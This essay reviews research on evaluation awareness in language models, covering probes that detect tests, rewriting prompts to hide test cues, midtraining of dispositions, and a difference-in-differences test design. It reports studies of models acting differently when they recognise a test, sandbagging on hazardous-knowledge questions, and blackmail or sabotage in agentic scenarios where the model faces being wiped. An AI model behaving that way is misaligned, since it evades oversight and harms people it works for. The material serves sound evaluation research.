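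The second probe was tested on prompts from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the collection. Devbunova concludes instead that paired training taught it to recognise the purpose of a prompt. But the probe correctly classified every opening line of a conversation, even though these lines contain little to show that they belong to a test. The users' messages also kept their usual subjects in benchmark format, which could explain why the probe classified only 7.2% of them as tests. Testing the probe on prompts from collections not used in its training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

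### How far the criticism applies

The criticism does not apply directly to how Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe. The two texts in each training pair have the same layout and differ only in the answer, so a difference between benchmark and chat formats could not have shaped the probe. The probe also separated tests from ordinary prompts better than simple surface features did. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.816, while a classifier based on prompt length scored 0.584 and one based on special characters scored 0.598.

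The criticism does apply to how Nguyen and colleagues selected the probe. They trained one for each of Llama's 80 layers and chose the layer and the classification threshold by performance on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. Noël (2026) reports in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that the test items in that part are synthetic multiple-choice questions, that the others are real user requests, and that most of them can be told apart by surface form. A direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial share of the scores published in two other studies. Noël did not reanalyse the probe that Xiong and colleagues used, so the share of its 0.816 score that comes from layout is unknown.

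Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured and slightly longer. Based on this observation, Xiong and colleagues instructed the rewriter to shorten the prompts and remove headings and lists. These edits change the same features that the probe might be mistaking for signs of a test, so a higher score after rewriting is weak evidence that a prompt no longer seems like a test to a model.

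The choice of rewrites also depended on the probe. Noël built 36 directions for the same distinction by varying how the prompts announced a test or ordinary use, while keeping the tasks identical. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same wording but different tasks. The models in this comparison were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, but the result suggests that another equally reasonable probe could have led to a different choice of rewrites.

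Some evidence also suggests that the direction has little influence on behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering the model with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. This result does not rule out an effect on lying in a role-play, which is a different behaviour.

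Devbunova doesn't claim that models are unable to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used test and deployment prompts matched in style, length and topic, and still found a difference between them inside all six models it examined. Its probes scored above 0.7, compared with 0.816 on the same scale for Nguyen and colleagues' probe. Something other than layout evidently helps models distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but a probe score alone does not identify it.

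### Test problems as homework requests

Another way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model whether a text comes from a test. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness*, a forum post, reports a preliminary experiment that used this method on 290 competition mathematics problems from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the problems as a student's requests for homework help, with typos and slang, but left the mathematical notation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the texts came from an evaluation, and the author averaged its answers over five phrasings of the question.

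Sonnet generally stopped identifying the rewritten problems as tests, and its ratings came close to those for real conversations. Its responses occasionally included comments on the odd combination of careless prose and perfectly formatted mathematics. The homework setting suits these problems because students do ask chatbots about mathematics.

The experiment measured whether the model recognised a test when asked, not whether recognising one changed its behaviour. To check that the rewritten problems were still solvable, the author had Sonnet answer one set of 30, but accidentally left the original test's formatting instructions in place. The author plans to repeat that check and test more models.

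Tests of dispositions may be harder to disguise than mathematics problems. A commenter on the post observed that safety tests often contain tensions that would be unusual in normal use. Rewriting can make Priya sound like a real analyst, but her conversation still has to contain a consequential mistake that she has overlooked. That situation may be a test cue, and a rewrite that preserves the test's content can't remove it.

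When a model works with files and tools, its environment can also reveal that it is being tested. A folder containing only the files a scenario requires might look suspicious even if the user's messages sound natural. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of real coding work to separate test awareness caused by the task from that caused by the environment.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead simulates the conversations a model has in real use. On three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while traditional tests had substantially higher rates. For the error-reporting assistant, starting from real conversations would also remove many of the generator's plots, which rewording cannot do.

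### Memorised questions and damaged questions

Rewriting can also test whether a model has memorised a benchmark. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) used 599 multiple-choice questions from ARC, a school science benchmark. Two models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen, each answered the questions and paraphrased them for the other, leaving the answer options unchanged.

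Both models did worse on the paraphrases. On the easier questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral's from 84% to 74%. On the harder ones, each lost 6 or 7 points. The models may have seen the questions during training and relied on remembered wording. They may also be sensitive to wording in general, or the paraphrases may have been faulty.

The automatic checks could not rule out faulty paraphrases. They required only that a paraphrase was not empty, differed from the original, and was at least 60% as long. Navarro Carranza read some of the accepted paraphrases and found that a few had added or lost information. A small number of these would be enough to explain the results. If a tenth of Qwen's easier questions had lost something essential, and Qwen then guessed among four options, its accuracy would have fallen by

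$$0.1\times(90-25)=6.5\text{ points},$$

which is about what happened. When three retries failed to produce an acceptable paraphrase, the original question stayed in the test, and this would have made the measured drop smaller.

Navarro Carranza did not check whether ARC appeared in the models' training data, so the drop in scores after paraphrasing is not good evidence of memorisation. A useful comparison would apply the same paraphrasing to new questions of similar difficulty, published after the models were trained, because memorisation can't explain a drop on those.

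*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a much stricter check and found no clear effect of rewording on behaviour. It studies how often models give priority to one side of a decision, which it calls the subject. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once. Two judges then checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, was in natural English and substantially changed the wording. If either judge objected on any point, the researchers removed the rewrite without trying to repair it. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in behaviour on the remaining 262 prompts.

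The large shifts in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* look more like an effect of the new task, since behaviour stayed fairly stable in the second experiment, where the task did not change. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments studied different behaviours and the second did not try to hide test cues. The second experiment's 262 prompts also belong to only 34 families of related scenarios, so it could have missed a small change.

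### Rewriting to remove the generator's advantage

Of all these experiments, the one closest to the developer's problem rewrites tests to remove an advantage of the model that wrote them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write benchmarks and then answer one another's questions. Yuan and colleagues defined self-bias as a model's advantage on its own test compared with a human-written one:

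$$B(M)=\frac{a_{\text{own}}(M)}{\bar a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{a_{\text{human}}(M)}{\bar a_{\text{human}}}.$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}(M)$ is the accuracy of model *M* on its own test, $a_{\text{human}}(M)$ is its accuracy on a human-written test on the same subject, and $\bar a$ is the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test. If a model scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written one, and the reference models average 60% on both, its self-bias is 0.10.

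The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures may be too low, because some of the models had probably seen the human-written benchmarks in training. That would raise their scores on those tests and hide part of their self-bias.

Most of the self-bias came from mistakes in the answer key. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and the mistake then counts as correct. To measure this, Yuan and colleagues had each model supply the key for human-written questions, which gave it an advantage of 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding.

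To measure the effect of style, researchers had each model paraphrase human-written questions and kept the human answers. The paraphrasing gave the model an advantage of only 0.0205 in mathematics and 0.0061 in language understanding. Its choice of subjects had a slightly larger effect, at 0.0247 and 0.0077. The two effects overlap, so their sum exceeds the total effect.

As one remedy for self-bias, *Silencer* sends each question to a randomly chosen generator to be paraphrased without changing its meaning. That generator may occasionally be the one that wrote the question. Yuan and colleagues also pooled the generators' ideas for subjects and had each generator correct its answer key using the others' answers. They then combined the generators' tests into one, giving more weight to those that seemed less biased. The table shows the self-bias that remained. Its starting values differ slightly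 from those above because they average many random selections of models.

| Remedies | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| Paraphrasing only | 0.1074 | 0.0759 | 0.1107 |
| Corrected answer keys only | 0.1109 | 0.0583 | 0.1021 |
| Paraphrasing, corrected keys and pooled subjects | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| The same, with the tests combined | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
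| The same, with weights | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

Paraphrasing alone reduced self-bias by about 11% in mathematics and 5% in language understanding, but did not reduce it in commonsense reasoning. The reduction of 0.013 in mathematics was more than half of the estimated effect of style. Paraphrasing could hardly have reduced self-bias much further, because the self-bias not due to style came from answers and subjects, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

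Combining the tests achieved most of the reduction, largely by diluting each generator's share of the questions. When three generators contribute equally, each supplies a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.10 should shrink to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 for a simple combination of three.

These results don't apply directly to the error-reporting assistant, because its test has no answer key that could favour the generator, and style could matter much more after fine-tuning on the generator's dialogues.

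Combining scores across generators would also keep the developer from seeing how much the assistant's behaviour depends on which model wrote the dialogue. Suppose the assistant reports 92% of the errors in dialogues by its own generator and 50% in dialogues by each of two others. The combined score is 64%, which looks like a moderate tendency to report errors, even though the assistant reports a much larger share of them in dialogues by its own generator.

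## Tests of dispositions trained on synthetic text

Most of the models evaluated with rewritten tests had only the dispositions they got from ordinary training. The error-reporting assistant's developer deliberately taught it a disposition with synthetic text, and four studies from 2026 tested dispositions of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude not to blackmail people or sabotage their work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether documents about well-behaved AI systems improve a model's conduct. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught models to follow an invented rulebook. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine a bad disposition to a special mode.

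All four used some form of midtraining, a stage between a model's first training on a huge body of text and its fine-tuning as an assistant. Researchers train the model on articles, stories and transcripts about how AI systems behave, hoping that it will behave the same way. The table shows who wrote the training data and the tests.

| Study | Training data | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Mostly Claude | Anthropic's blackmail and sabotage scenarios, and a broader automated audit |
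| OpenAI | Synthetic documents from earlier work by Tice and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions from the same work; chat and agent tests from several sources, including real ChatGPT conversations |
| Baines and colleagues | Five models for the documents; a program for the demonstrations, with wording by Claude Fable 5 | The same program, with other wording by Claude Fable 5 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hermes 4 70B for the documents; an existing set of harmful advice, partly reworded by GPT-4o-mini | New questions from the process that produced the harmful advice, and six other tests |

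In the last three studies, the test closest to the training data came from the same process as some of that data. The connection is strongest in the OpenAI study, because Tice and colleagues had used some of the test questions as starting points for the training articles.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's tests share a style with Claude's training data. The instructions for writing the training documents banned seven common names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily, to avoid repetition. The blackmail test has a character called David Chen. A model may have helped write the test, or its author may have picked a common surname.

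### Training close to the test and far from it

In Anthropic's tests, Claude works as an agent and has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of situations very similar to those in the test. Claude had written the transcripts, and a judge model had removed any in which the assistant gave in to temptation. This lowered the rate at which the model gave in only to 15%. They then had Claude write new responses under an extra system prompt that encouraged it to be open and to leave final decisions to people. They removed this prompt before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the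 ethics of the assistant's choice. Fine-tuning on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

These results don't fit a simple version of the resemblance explanation. Claude wrote both sets of transcripts, and both showed good conduct in situations like those in the test. An assistant that had merely learned how such text usually continues should have done well after training on either set. The reasoning in the responses evidently accounted for much of the difference in results, but the improvement did not extend to the broader audit.

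The most effective training data looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold and helps the architect think through the decision. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the rate on the three tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audit.

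Claude's better conduct carried over to new subjects, from giving advice to acting, and from plain chat to using tools. Style is harder to rule out as a cause, because Claude wrote all the advice and Kutasov and colleagues did not vary its prose separately. Subliminal learning is another possible cause, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the training data for a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4's prompt for this work included Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character Claude should have.

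Released models show a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like scenarios. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the gap.

### Rewriting the advice conversations

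Claude rewrote the advice data in two steps. In one, it followed the researchers' guidance to make the users' messages closer to what a person would type. The researchers had complained that the messages were long, tidy and full of background, and that users introduced themselves by name, all of which are source cues. In the other step, Claude revised the assistant's responses to bring them closer to the constitution.

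With both steps, the misalignment rate was about 1%. It was 2% without the revision of the users' messages, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without the revision of the responses. Making the prompts sound more human had no measurable effect on the three tests, but the rate was already too low to improve much. The revision also changed how much background a message contained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of style.

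In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues turned each constitution document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. Format can therefore affect what a model learns from nearly the same content, although these tests mainly measured knowledge rather than conduct.

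Kutasov and colleagues also tested versions of the research sabotage scenario that differed only in the AI's name, which was Claude in one version and randomly chosen in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under the other names. The researchers suggest that a different name detaches the model from the character that its safety training gave it. A rewriter that renamed the assistant in a test dialogue could change the score in the same way, so the fidelity check should cover the assistant's name.

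### From multiple-choice questions to chats and agents

OpenAI used three copies of a model similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems choose the right action, another on the same number of documents in which they choose the wrong one, and the third on neither. It then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training.

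On the multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. OpenAI shows the scores only in a graph but describes the gap as smaller than the one Tice and colleagues found, which was about 15 points (75% against 60%). The gap was smaller still on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety, which are slightly less similar to the training articles. OpenAI writes in the post's summary that such effects "tend to disappear" after reasoning training. The detailed results support a weaker conclusion, because the copies still differed clearly.

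The difference mostly disappeared on the seven chat tests. The copy trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored similarly on five of them. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as high as the copy trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model. On tests of agents, such as impossible coding tasks that could lead a model to cheat, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

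The effect of the documents disappeared in a chat test that uses real conversations, taken from ChatGPT traffic at points where models tended to deceive the user. It was also absent from a chat test of 150 model-written questions, so human wording can't be the whole explanation. Those questions may have differed in style from the training articles, and the chat tests also ask for a free response instead of a choice between two options.

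### An invented rulebook in 100 templates

Baines and colleagues controlled their tests much more closely. Their models act as clerks who assign crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. A clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year. After midtraining on documents about one of these motives, each model saw 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives lead to the same choice. The test used cases in which the motives lead to different choices.

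GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, followed the charter in 90% of these cases after training on 190 million tokens about it, and in 37% after training on unrelated documents. Both versions received the same demonstrations and test, so the documents must have caused the difference. Five models wrote those documents and a sixth, Claude Fable 5, worded the test, so a writing style common to both is an unlikely cause.

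The motive was easy to override. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk breaks the charter to save money, the share of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%. A conversational test would have missed this change, because in conversation the two versions of the model showed equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to say that they would put rules before profit.

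The documents also had less effect on rules that the demonstrations left out. In another experiment, the demonstrations always favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. GLM-4.5-Air followed the five almost perfectly. It followed the other two in 53% of cases with training on the documents about the charter and in 19% without it. The figures for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, were 37% and 26%.

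Documents that worked through an actual assignment mattered most. Gemma 3 12B chose according to the charter in 22% of cases without the charter documents and 65% with them. When all the documents only discussed the rules, the figure was 37%. Baines and colleagues illustrate the difference with two company memos about correcting an assignment, only one of which compares four crews on their figures and names the right one. In this experiment, resemblance to the test's content had a large effect even though the documents and the test had different authors. Most results come from a single training run per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

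The researchers varied the style of the test items while controlling their content almost perfectly. Claude Fable 5 wrote 100 templates, each a short program that turns the record of a case into a message. Some produce memos, tables or letters, and one produces a chat that begins "u up? im on nights at the harbour office again". The program inserts the names and numbers, so it can't misstate a crew's record as a model might. The researchers used 90 templates for the demonstrations and kept ten for the test.

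Running the same cases through familiar and unfamiliar templates would show how much the score depends on wording. Baines and colleagues report their main results for the ten unfamiliar templates but give no matching figures for the other 90. Their results therefore show that the preference for the charter extends to new layouts, but not whether it is weaker there. All 100 templates also have the same author.

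Most demonstrations end with a fixed line such as "Assignment: R328=Kest", but a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B used ten differently worded replies for each template. The effects of midtraining hardly changed. This experiment compares styles while holding the content constant, but the content is only the name of a crew. A reply in which an assistant admits a mistake has many more details that new wording could affect.

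### The same bad advice in five styles

O'Brien and colleagues come closest to varying the style of all the training data for a disposition. They wanted a model to learn a dataset's harmless traits, such as answering in German, but not its harmful conduct. Their midtraining documents describe a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token, in which AI systems may misbehave although they behave well everywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with this token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

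The bad-advice dataset contains 18,447 short conversations about money, health and extreme sports. O'Brien and colleagues made four more versions of it by changing only the assistant's replies. GPT-4o-mini wrote the versions in German, Shakespearean English and rhyming verse, and a simple program converted the replies to capital letters for the fourth. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the five versions and gave all the copies the same tests.

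The paper describes the five versions as differing only in surface form. This is true of the one in capital letters, but not quite of the one in verse. In the paper's example, the original claim that lesser-known cryptocurrencies "can result in huge returns within just a few months" becomes "In months, you'll find your riches start to bloom" in the poem. This change turns a possibility into a certainty, which arguably makes the advice worse. The paper's account of the rewriting doesn't mention a check that the new versions kept the original meaning.

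The main results are averages over the five styles, so they do not show whether style affected how much misconduct the model learned. On new questions like those in the training data, the midtrained model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. On the six other tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. O'Brien and colleagues report results by style only for how well the styles themselves carried over to the tests. German and Shakespearean English carried over about as well as with a standard method in which the model is openly asked for bad advice during training, while verse and capital letters carried over less well.

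Adding the quarantine token to the system prompt lowered the model's scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness on a personality questionnaire and raised its scores for extraversion and neuroticism. Each change went in the same direction for all five styles of training replies, although style may have affected its size.

Separate misconduct figures for each style would show whether a model learns more bad conduct from prose than from verse, but not whether rewriting the test affects the results, because every copy answered the same questions in the same ordinary English.

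O'Brien and colleagues made small changes to the prompts surrounding the test questions. The normal system prompt was "You are an AI assistant." In three other versions, they added that the assistant was in sandbox, simulation or quarantine mode, using ordinary words instead of the invented token.

| Word added to the system prompt | Harmful advice on questions like the training data | Misconduct on the six other tests |
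|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on bad advice, the rates were 0% and 2% with all four prompts, so the added words did not cause misconduct by themselves. This looks like conditional misalignment, although the meaning of the words is also relevant, since they suggest that the model's actions have no real consequences.

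In a reinforcement learning experiment, each training prompt combined a request for advice with unrelated formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks. When the researchers added similar rules to the test questions, misconduct rose in the models without special midtraining and, less steeply, in the midtrained ones. It barely rose in models trained with prompts that openly asked for bad advice. The questions themselves had not changed, so this is good evidence that a familiar format can make a trained disposition look stronger. However, the added rules also gave the model a second task, so the test changed more than style.

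The study also makes the opposite comparison, changing the content of the documents but keeping the process that writes them. In some control documents, the special mode makes an AI relate every question to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. In others, the mode changes nothing. The control documents lowered misconduct on the six other tests by an average of 13 points, compared with 20 points for the documents about unsafe behaviour, so about two thirds of the improvement appeared without any description of misconduct. The content mattered much more on questions that resembled the training data, where the reductions were 9 and 32 points.

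### Why a distant test can't isolate style

None of the four studies gave a trained model the same test items in both their original and rewritten wording. They mostly compare performance on near and distant tests, and a distant test changes the topic, format, task and style together. In the OpenAI study, for example, the multiple-choice questions present a story about an AI and ask the model to judge conduct by choosing between two options. The impossible coding tasks, which have a different author, present a programming problem, ask for working code and test the model's own conduct.

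To see what such a comparison leaves out, write the assistant's score as *r* with four digits, for topic, format, task and style. A digit is 1 if the test matches the training data in that respect and 0 if it differs. The difference between a near test and a distant one is then

$$r_{1111}-r_{0000}=(r_{1111}-r_{1110})+(r_{1110}-r_{1100})+(r_{1100}-r_{1000})+(r_{1000}-r_{0000}).$$

The terms on the right are the effects of changing the style, then the task, the format and the topic. The two tests give only the total on the left. Suppose the error-reporting assistant scores 92% on the near test and 60% on the distant one. The change in style could account for all of this 32-point drop or none of it. It could even have lowered the score by 45 points, if the new task is easier and raised it by 13.

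An unchanged score is just as hard to interpret. If the assistant scores 92% on both tests, the new style might have lowered its score by 20 points while more obvious errors raised it by 20. The effect of style may also depend on the other three features. For example, an assistant might respond to the generator's phrasing only when the plot is also familiar. The measured effect of style would then depend on whether the style was changed first or last.

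Testing an untrained copy of the model, as OpenAI did, helps account for differences in difficulty between the tests. But if the benefit of training shrinks from 82 points on the near test to 30 on the distant one, the comparison still doesn't show which of the four changes caused the drop.

The developer of the error-reporting assistant would have the same difficulty with logs of real working sessions, which differ from the generator's dialogues in all four respects. A fall from 92% to 60% on the logs would show that the same-generator test predicted real use poorly, but not whether rewording the test's items would have improved the prediction.

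## A test design that separates the explanations

If the developer rewords only the generator's dialogues, a change in score could have several causes. Rewording human-written dialogues too helps separate these causes, because those dialogues never contained the generator's style. The test then has four sets of items, the original and reworded versions of each kind of dialogue.

| Who invented the situation | Original wording | Rewriter's wording |
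|---|---|---|
| The generator | O | R(O) |
| People | H | R(H) |

The same rewriter produces R(O) and R(H), using the same instructions and fidelity check. If no rewrite of an item passes the check, the original is also removed from the test, so that every remaining item appears in both wordings.

The design follows from the problem and isn't an established protocol. The reasoning behind it is common in other fields, but none of the studies described so far ran all four sets on a model with a trained disposition.

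### Measuring what training added

Even a model without special training finds some errors easier to report than others. The developer therefore tests the assistant before and after fine-tuning and calculates, for each set *S*,

$$D(S)=p_{\text{trained}}(S)-p_{\text{untrained}}(S),$$

where *p* is the share of errors that the assistant reports. Suppose a new version of the error-reporting assistant, trained on fewer dialogues than before, gives these results.

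| Items | Untrained | Trained | Gain *D*, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 10% | 70% | 60 |
| R(O) | 14% | 54% | 40 |
| H | 12% | 37% | 25 |
| R(H) | 17% | 35% | 18 |

On the human-written dialogues, rewriting lowered the trained assistant's rate by 2 points and raised the untrained assistant's rate by 5, so the gain from training fell by 7 points.

### The calculation

In the simplest model, each gain is a sum of separate effects:

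$$D(O)=t+c$$

$$D(R(O))=t+r+a-d$$

$$D(H)=h$$

$$D(R(H))=h+a-d$$

Here *t* is the gain on the generator's situations when nothing in their format or wording reveals their source, and *h* is the gain on situations that people invented. Source cues in the format and wording add *c*, of which *r* remains after rewriting. The rewriter's own style adds *a*, and damage to the content subtracts *d*.

Subtracting the gain after rewriting from the gain before it gives

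$$D(O)-D(R(O))=c-r-(a-d)$$

for the generator's dialogues and

$$D(H)-D(R(H))=-(a-d)$$

for the human-written ones. The difference between these two results is

$$[D(O)-D(R(O))]-[D(H)-D(R(H))]=c-r.$$

The subtraction cancels the effects of the rewriter's style and of the damage, leaving the effect of the source cues that rewriting removed. In the example, that effect is (60 − 40) − (25 − 18) = 13 points. A developer who rewrote only the generator's dialogues would have estimated it at 20 points.

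The original gap between O and H was 35 points. Rewriting removed 13 of them, and the gap between R(O) and R(H) is still 22. According to the model, these 22 points are

$$D(R(O))-D(R(H))=(t-h)+r.$$

They may come from residual cues in the wording, or from the generator's choice of content, if the assistant has learned that an admission usually follows a certain plot. Or the assistant may have a real but narrow disposition, such as reporting misread figures but not wrong assumptions.

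The four sets can't settle this, because the four equations contain five unknowns (*a* − *d* counts as one). Two very different assistants would produce the same results:

| Assistant | *t* | *h* | *c* | *r* | *a* − *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting removed every cue in the wording | 47 | 25 | 13 | 0 | −7 |
| Training helps equally on both kinds of content | 25 | 25 | 35 | 22 | −7 |

The generator's style accounts for 13 of the 60 points on the original test in the top row and 35 in the bottom row. A source classifier retrained on the rewritten items can show that cues remain, but not how many points they contribute to the score.

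### Precedents in experimental method

Comparing the change in one group with the change in another is called difference-in-differences. Economists use it to study policies by comparing people a policy affects with people it doesn't. Since *D* is itself a difference, the four-set design is closer to an extension called triple differences. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) gives the example of a ban on asking job applicants about criminal records. Employers that never asked serve as a placebo group, because the ban doesn't require them to change anything. If their hiring changes anyway, researchers attribute the change to something other than the ban and subtract it.

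The human-written dialogues are the placebo group in the four-set design. They contain none of the generator's style, so if rewriting lowers the gain on them, removing that style can't be the cause. Using the same rewriter on both sets cancels its side effects only if those effects are equal in both. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) states this condition for triple differences in general.

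A related method, the negative control, looks for an effect where none should occur. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that finding one casts doubt on the main result. The developer could add dialogues in which the assistant has made no error. If the trained assistant confesses to an error in 30% of the generator's error-free dialogues and 3% of the human-written ones, something about the generator's text must be prompting the confessions. A low rate would be less conclusive if there were only a few such dialogues, because a small placebo sample can fail to reveal a bias that exists (*The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies*, 2022).

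Researchers have used similar comparisons on language models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) applies difference-in-differences to memorisation. The method assumes that a model's performance on different batches of text would have followed similar trends if it had trained on none of them. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on both original and updated versions of a benchmark's questions, before and after training the models on the benchmark. They point out that a trained model's lower score on the updated questions is hard to interpret without the untrained model's score.

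*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) comes closest to testing a trained disposition in this way. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers, and measured changes in traits such as self-interest. The self-interest test had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. Kaplan wanted to measure drift precisely, so the study did not compare questions from different sources.

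### When effects do not simply add up

The estimate of 13 points is correct only if the damage lowers both gains by the same number of points. It may instead lower them by the same proportion. If 28% of the rewrites hid the error so well that no assistant could report it, the gain on the human-written dialogues would fall from 25 to 18, as in the example. The gain on the generator's dialogues would fall from 60 to 43.2, even if style had no effect on the assistant. Only the remaining 3.2 points, from 43.2 to 40, would be evidence of source cues.

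The untrained assistant reported slightly more errors in the rewrites than in the original texts, so it seems unlikely that rewriting had removed over a quarter of the errors. People could confirm this by checking a sample of the rewrites for the original errors.

The estimated cue effect also depends on the scale of measurement. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that the assumption behind difference-in-differences can hold on one scale and fail on another unless strict conditions are met. A common alternative to percentage points is log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In the example, the estimated cue effect accounts for 65% of the drop from O to R(O) in percentage points and 54% in log-odds. If the estimate had opposite signs on the two scales, the developer could not draw a conclusion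 about source cues.

### When rewriting affects the two sets differently

Let the rewriter's style and damage have different effects on the two sets, with subscripts for the set. The calculation then gives

$$c-r+(a_H-a_O)+(d_O-d_H).$$

If damage from rewriting lowers scores on the human-written dialogues by 10 points more than on the generator's dialogues, the estimate is 10 points too low. If the rewriter's clearer prose raises scores only on the human-written dialogues, the estimate is too high.

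Such differences are likely because rewriters tend to change human writing more than model writing. The tendency is strong enough that *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses it to detect machine text, and *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) trains a rewriter to strengthen it.

The developer can compare how many words the rewriter changed in each set. To check whether the rewrites also made errors easier to find, the developer can ask the untrained assistant whether each dialogue contains an error, before and after rewriting. If its success rate rises from 70% to 85% on the human-written dialogues but stays at 85% on the generator's, the rewriter has changed the difficulty of only the human-written set.

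### When rates are near 0% or 100%

If the disposition alone brought the assistant's reporting rate on O to 95%, source cues could raise it by at most 5 points, however strongly the assistant responded to them.

Low rates cause the opposite error. Suppose rewriting would reduce the gain from training by 30 points in each set if the gain were large enough, but training raised the rate on human-written dialogues by only 12 points. That gain can fall by at most 12 points unless training begins to lower the rate, so the calculation would wrongly include the other 18 points in the effect of source cues.

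In one of Kaplan's experiments, a model trained on data that was 75% harmful gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than its comparison model when it answered directly, but only about 1 point less often when it reasoned first. Reasoning also raised the comparison model's rate from 84% to 97%, which left less room for a difference to show. Kaplan calculates that this ceiling effect can explain only part of the narrowing, but it would be enough to distort a comparison between item sets. The developer should therefore test the assistant with and without reasoning, and choose dialogues on which its rates are well away from 0% and 100%.

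A method from research on memorised benchmarks can correct for some differences in difficulty. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) ran 20 reference models on an original benchmark and a comparison benchmark, then fitted a curve that predicts the original score from the comparison score. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, leaving 35 points unexplained. The developer could fit one such curve for O and R(O) and another for H and R(H). This would work only if the reference models reported errors at widely varying rates, and most models without special training may report very few errors.

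### Human dialogues from the generator's outlines

A fifth set could supply the missing equation. To build it, someone reduces each of the generator's dialogues to a list of facts, such as the two revenue figures, who wrote each one, the deadline and Priya's requests. Human writers who haven't seen the original then write a new dialogue from the list. The new dialogues keep the generator's situations but not its wording, so the gain on them should be close to *t*.

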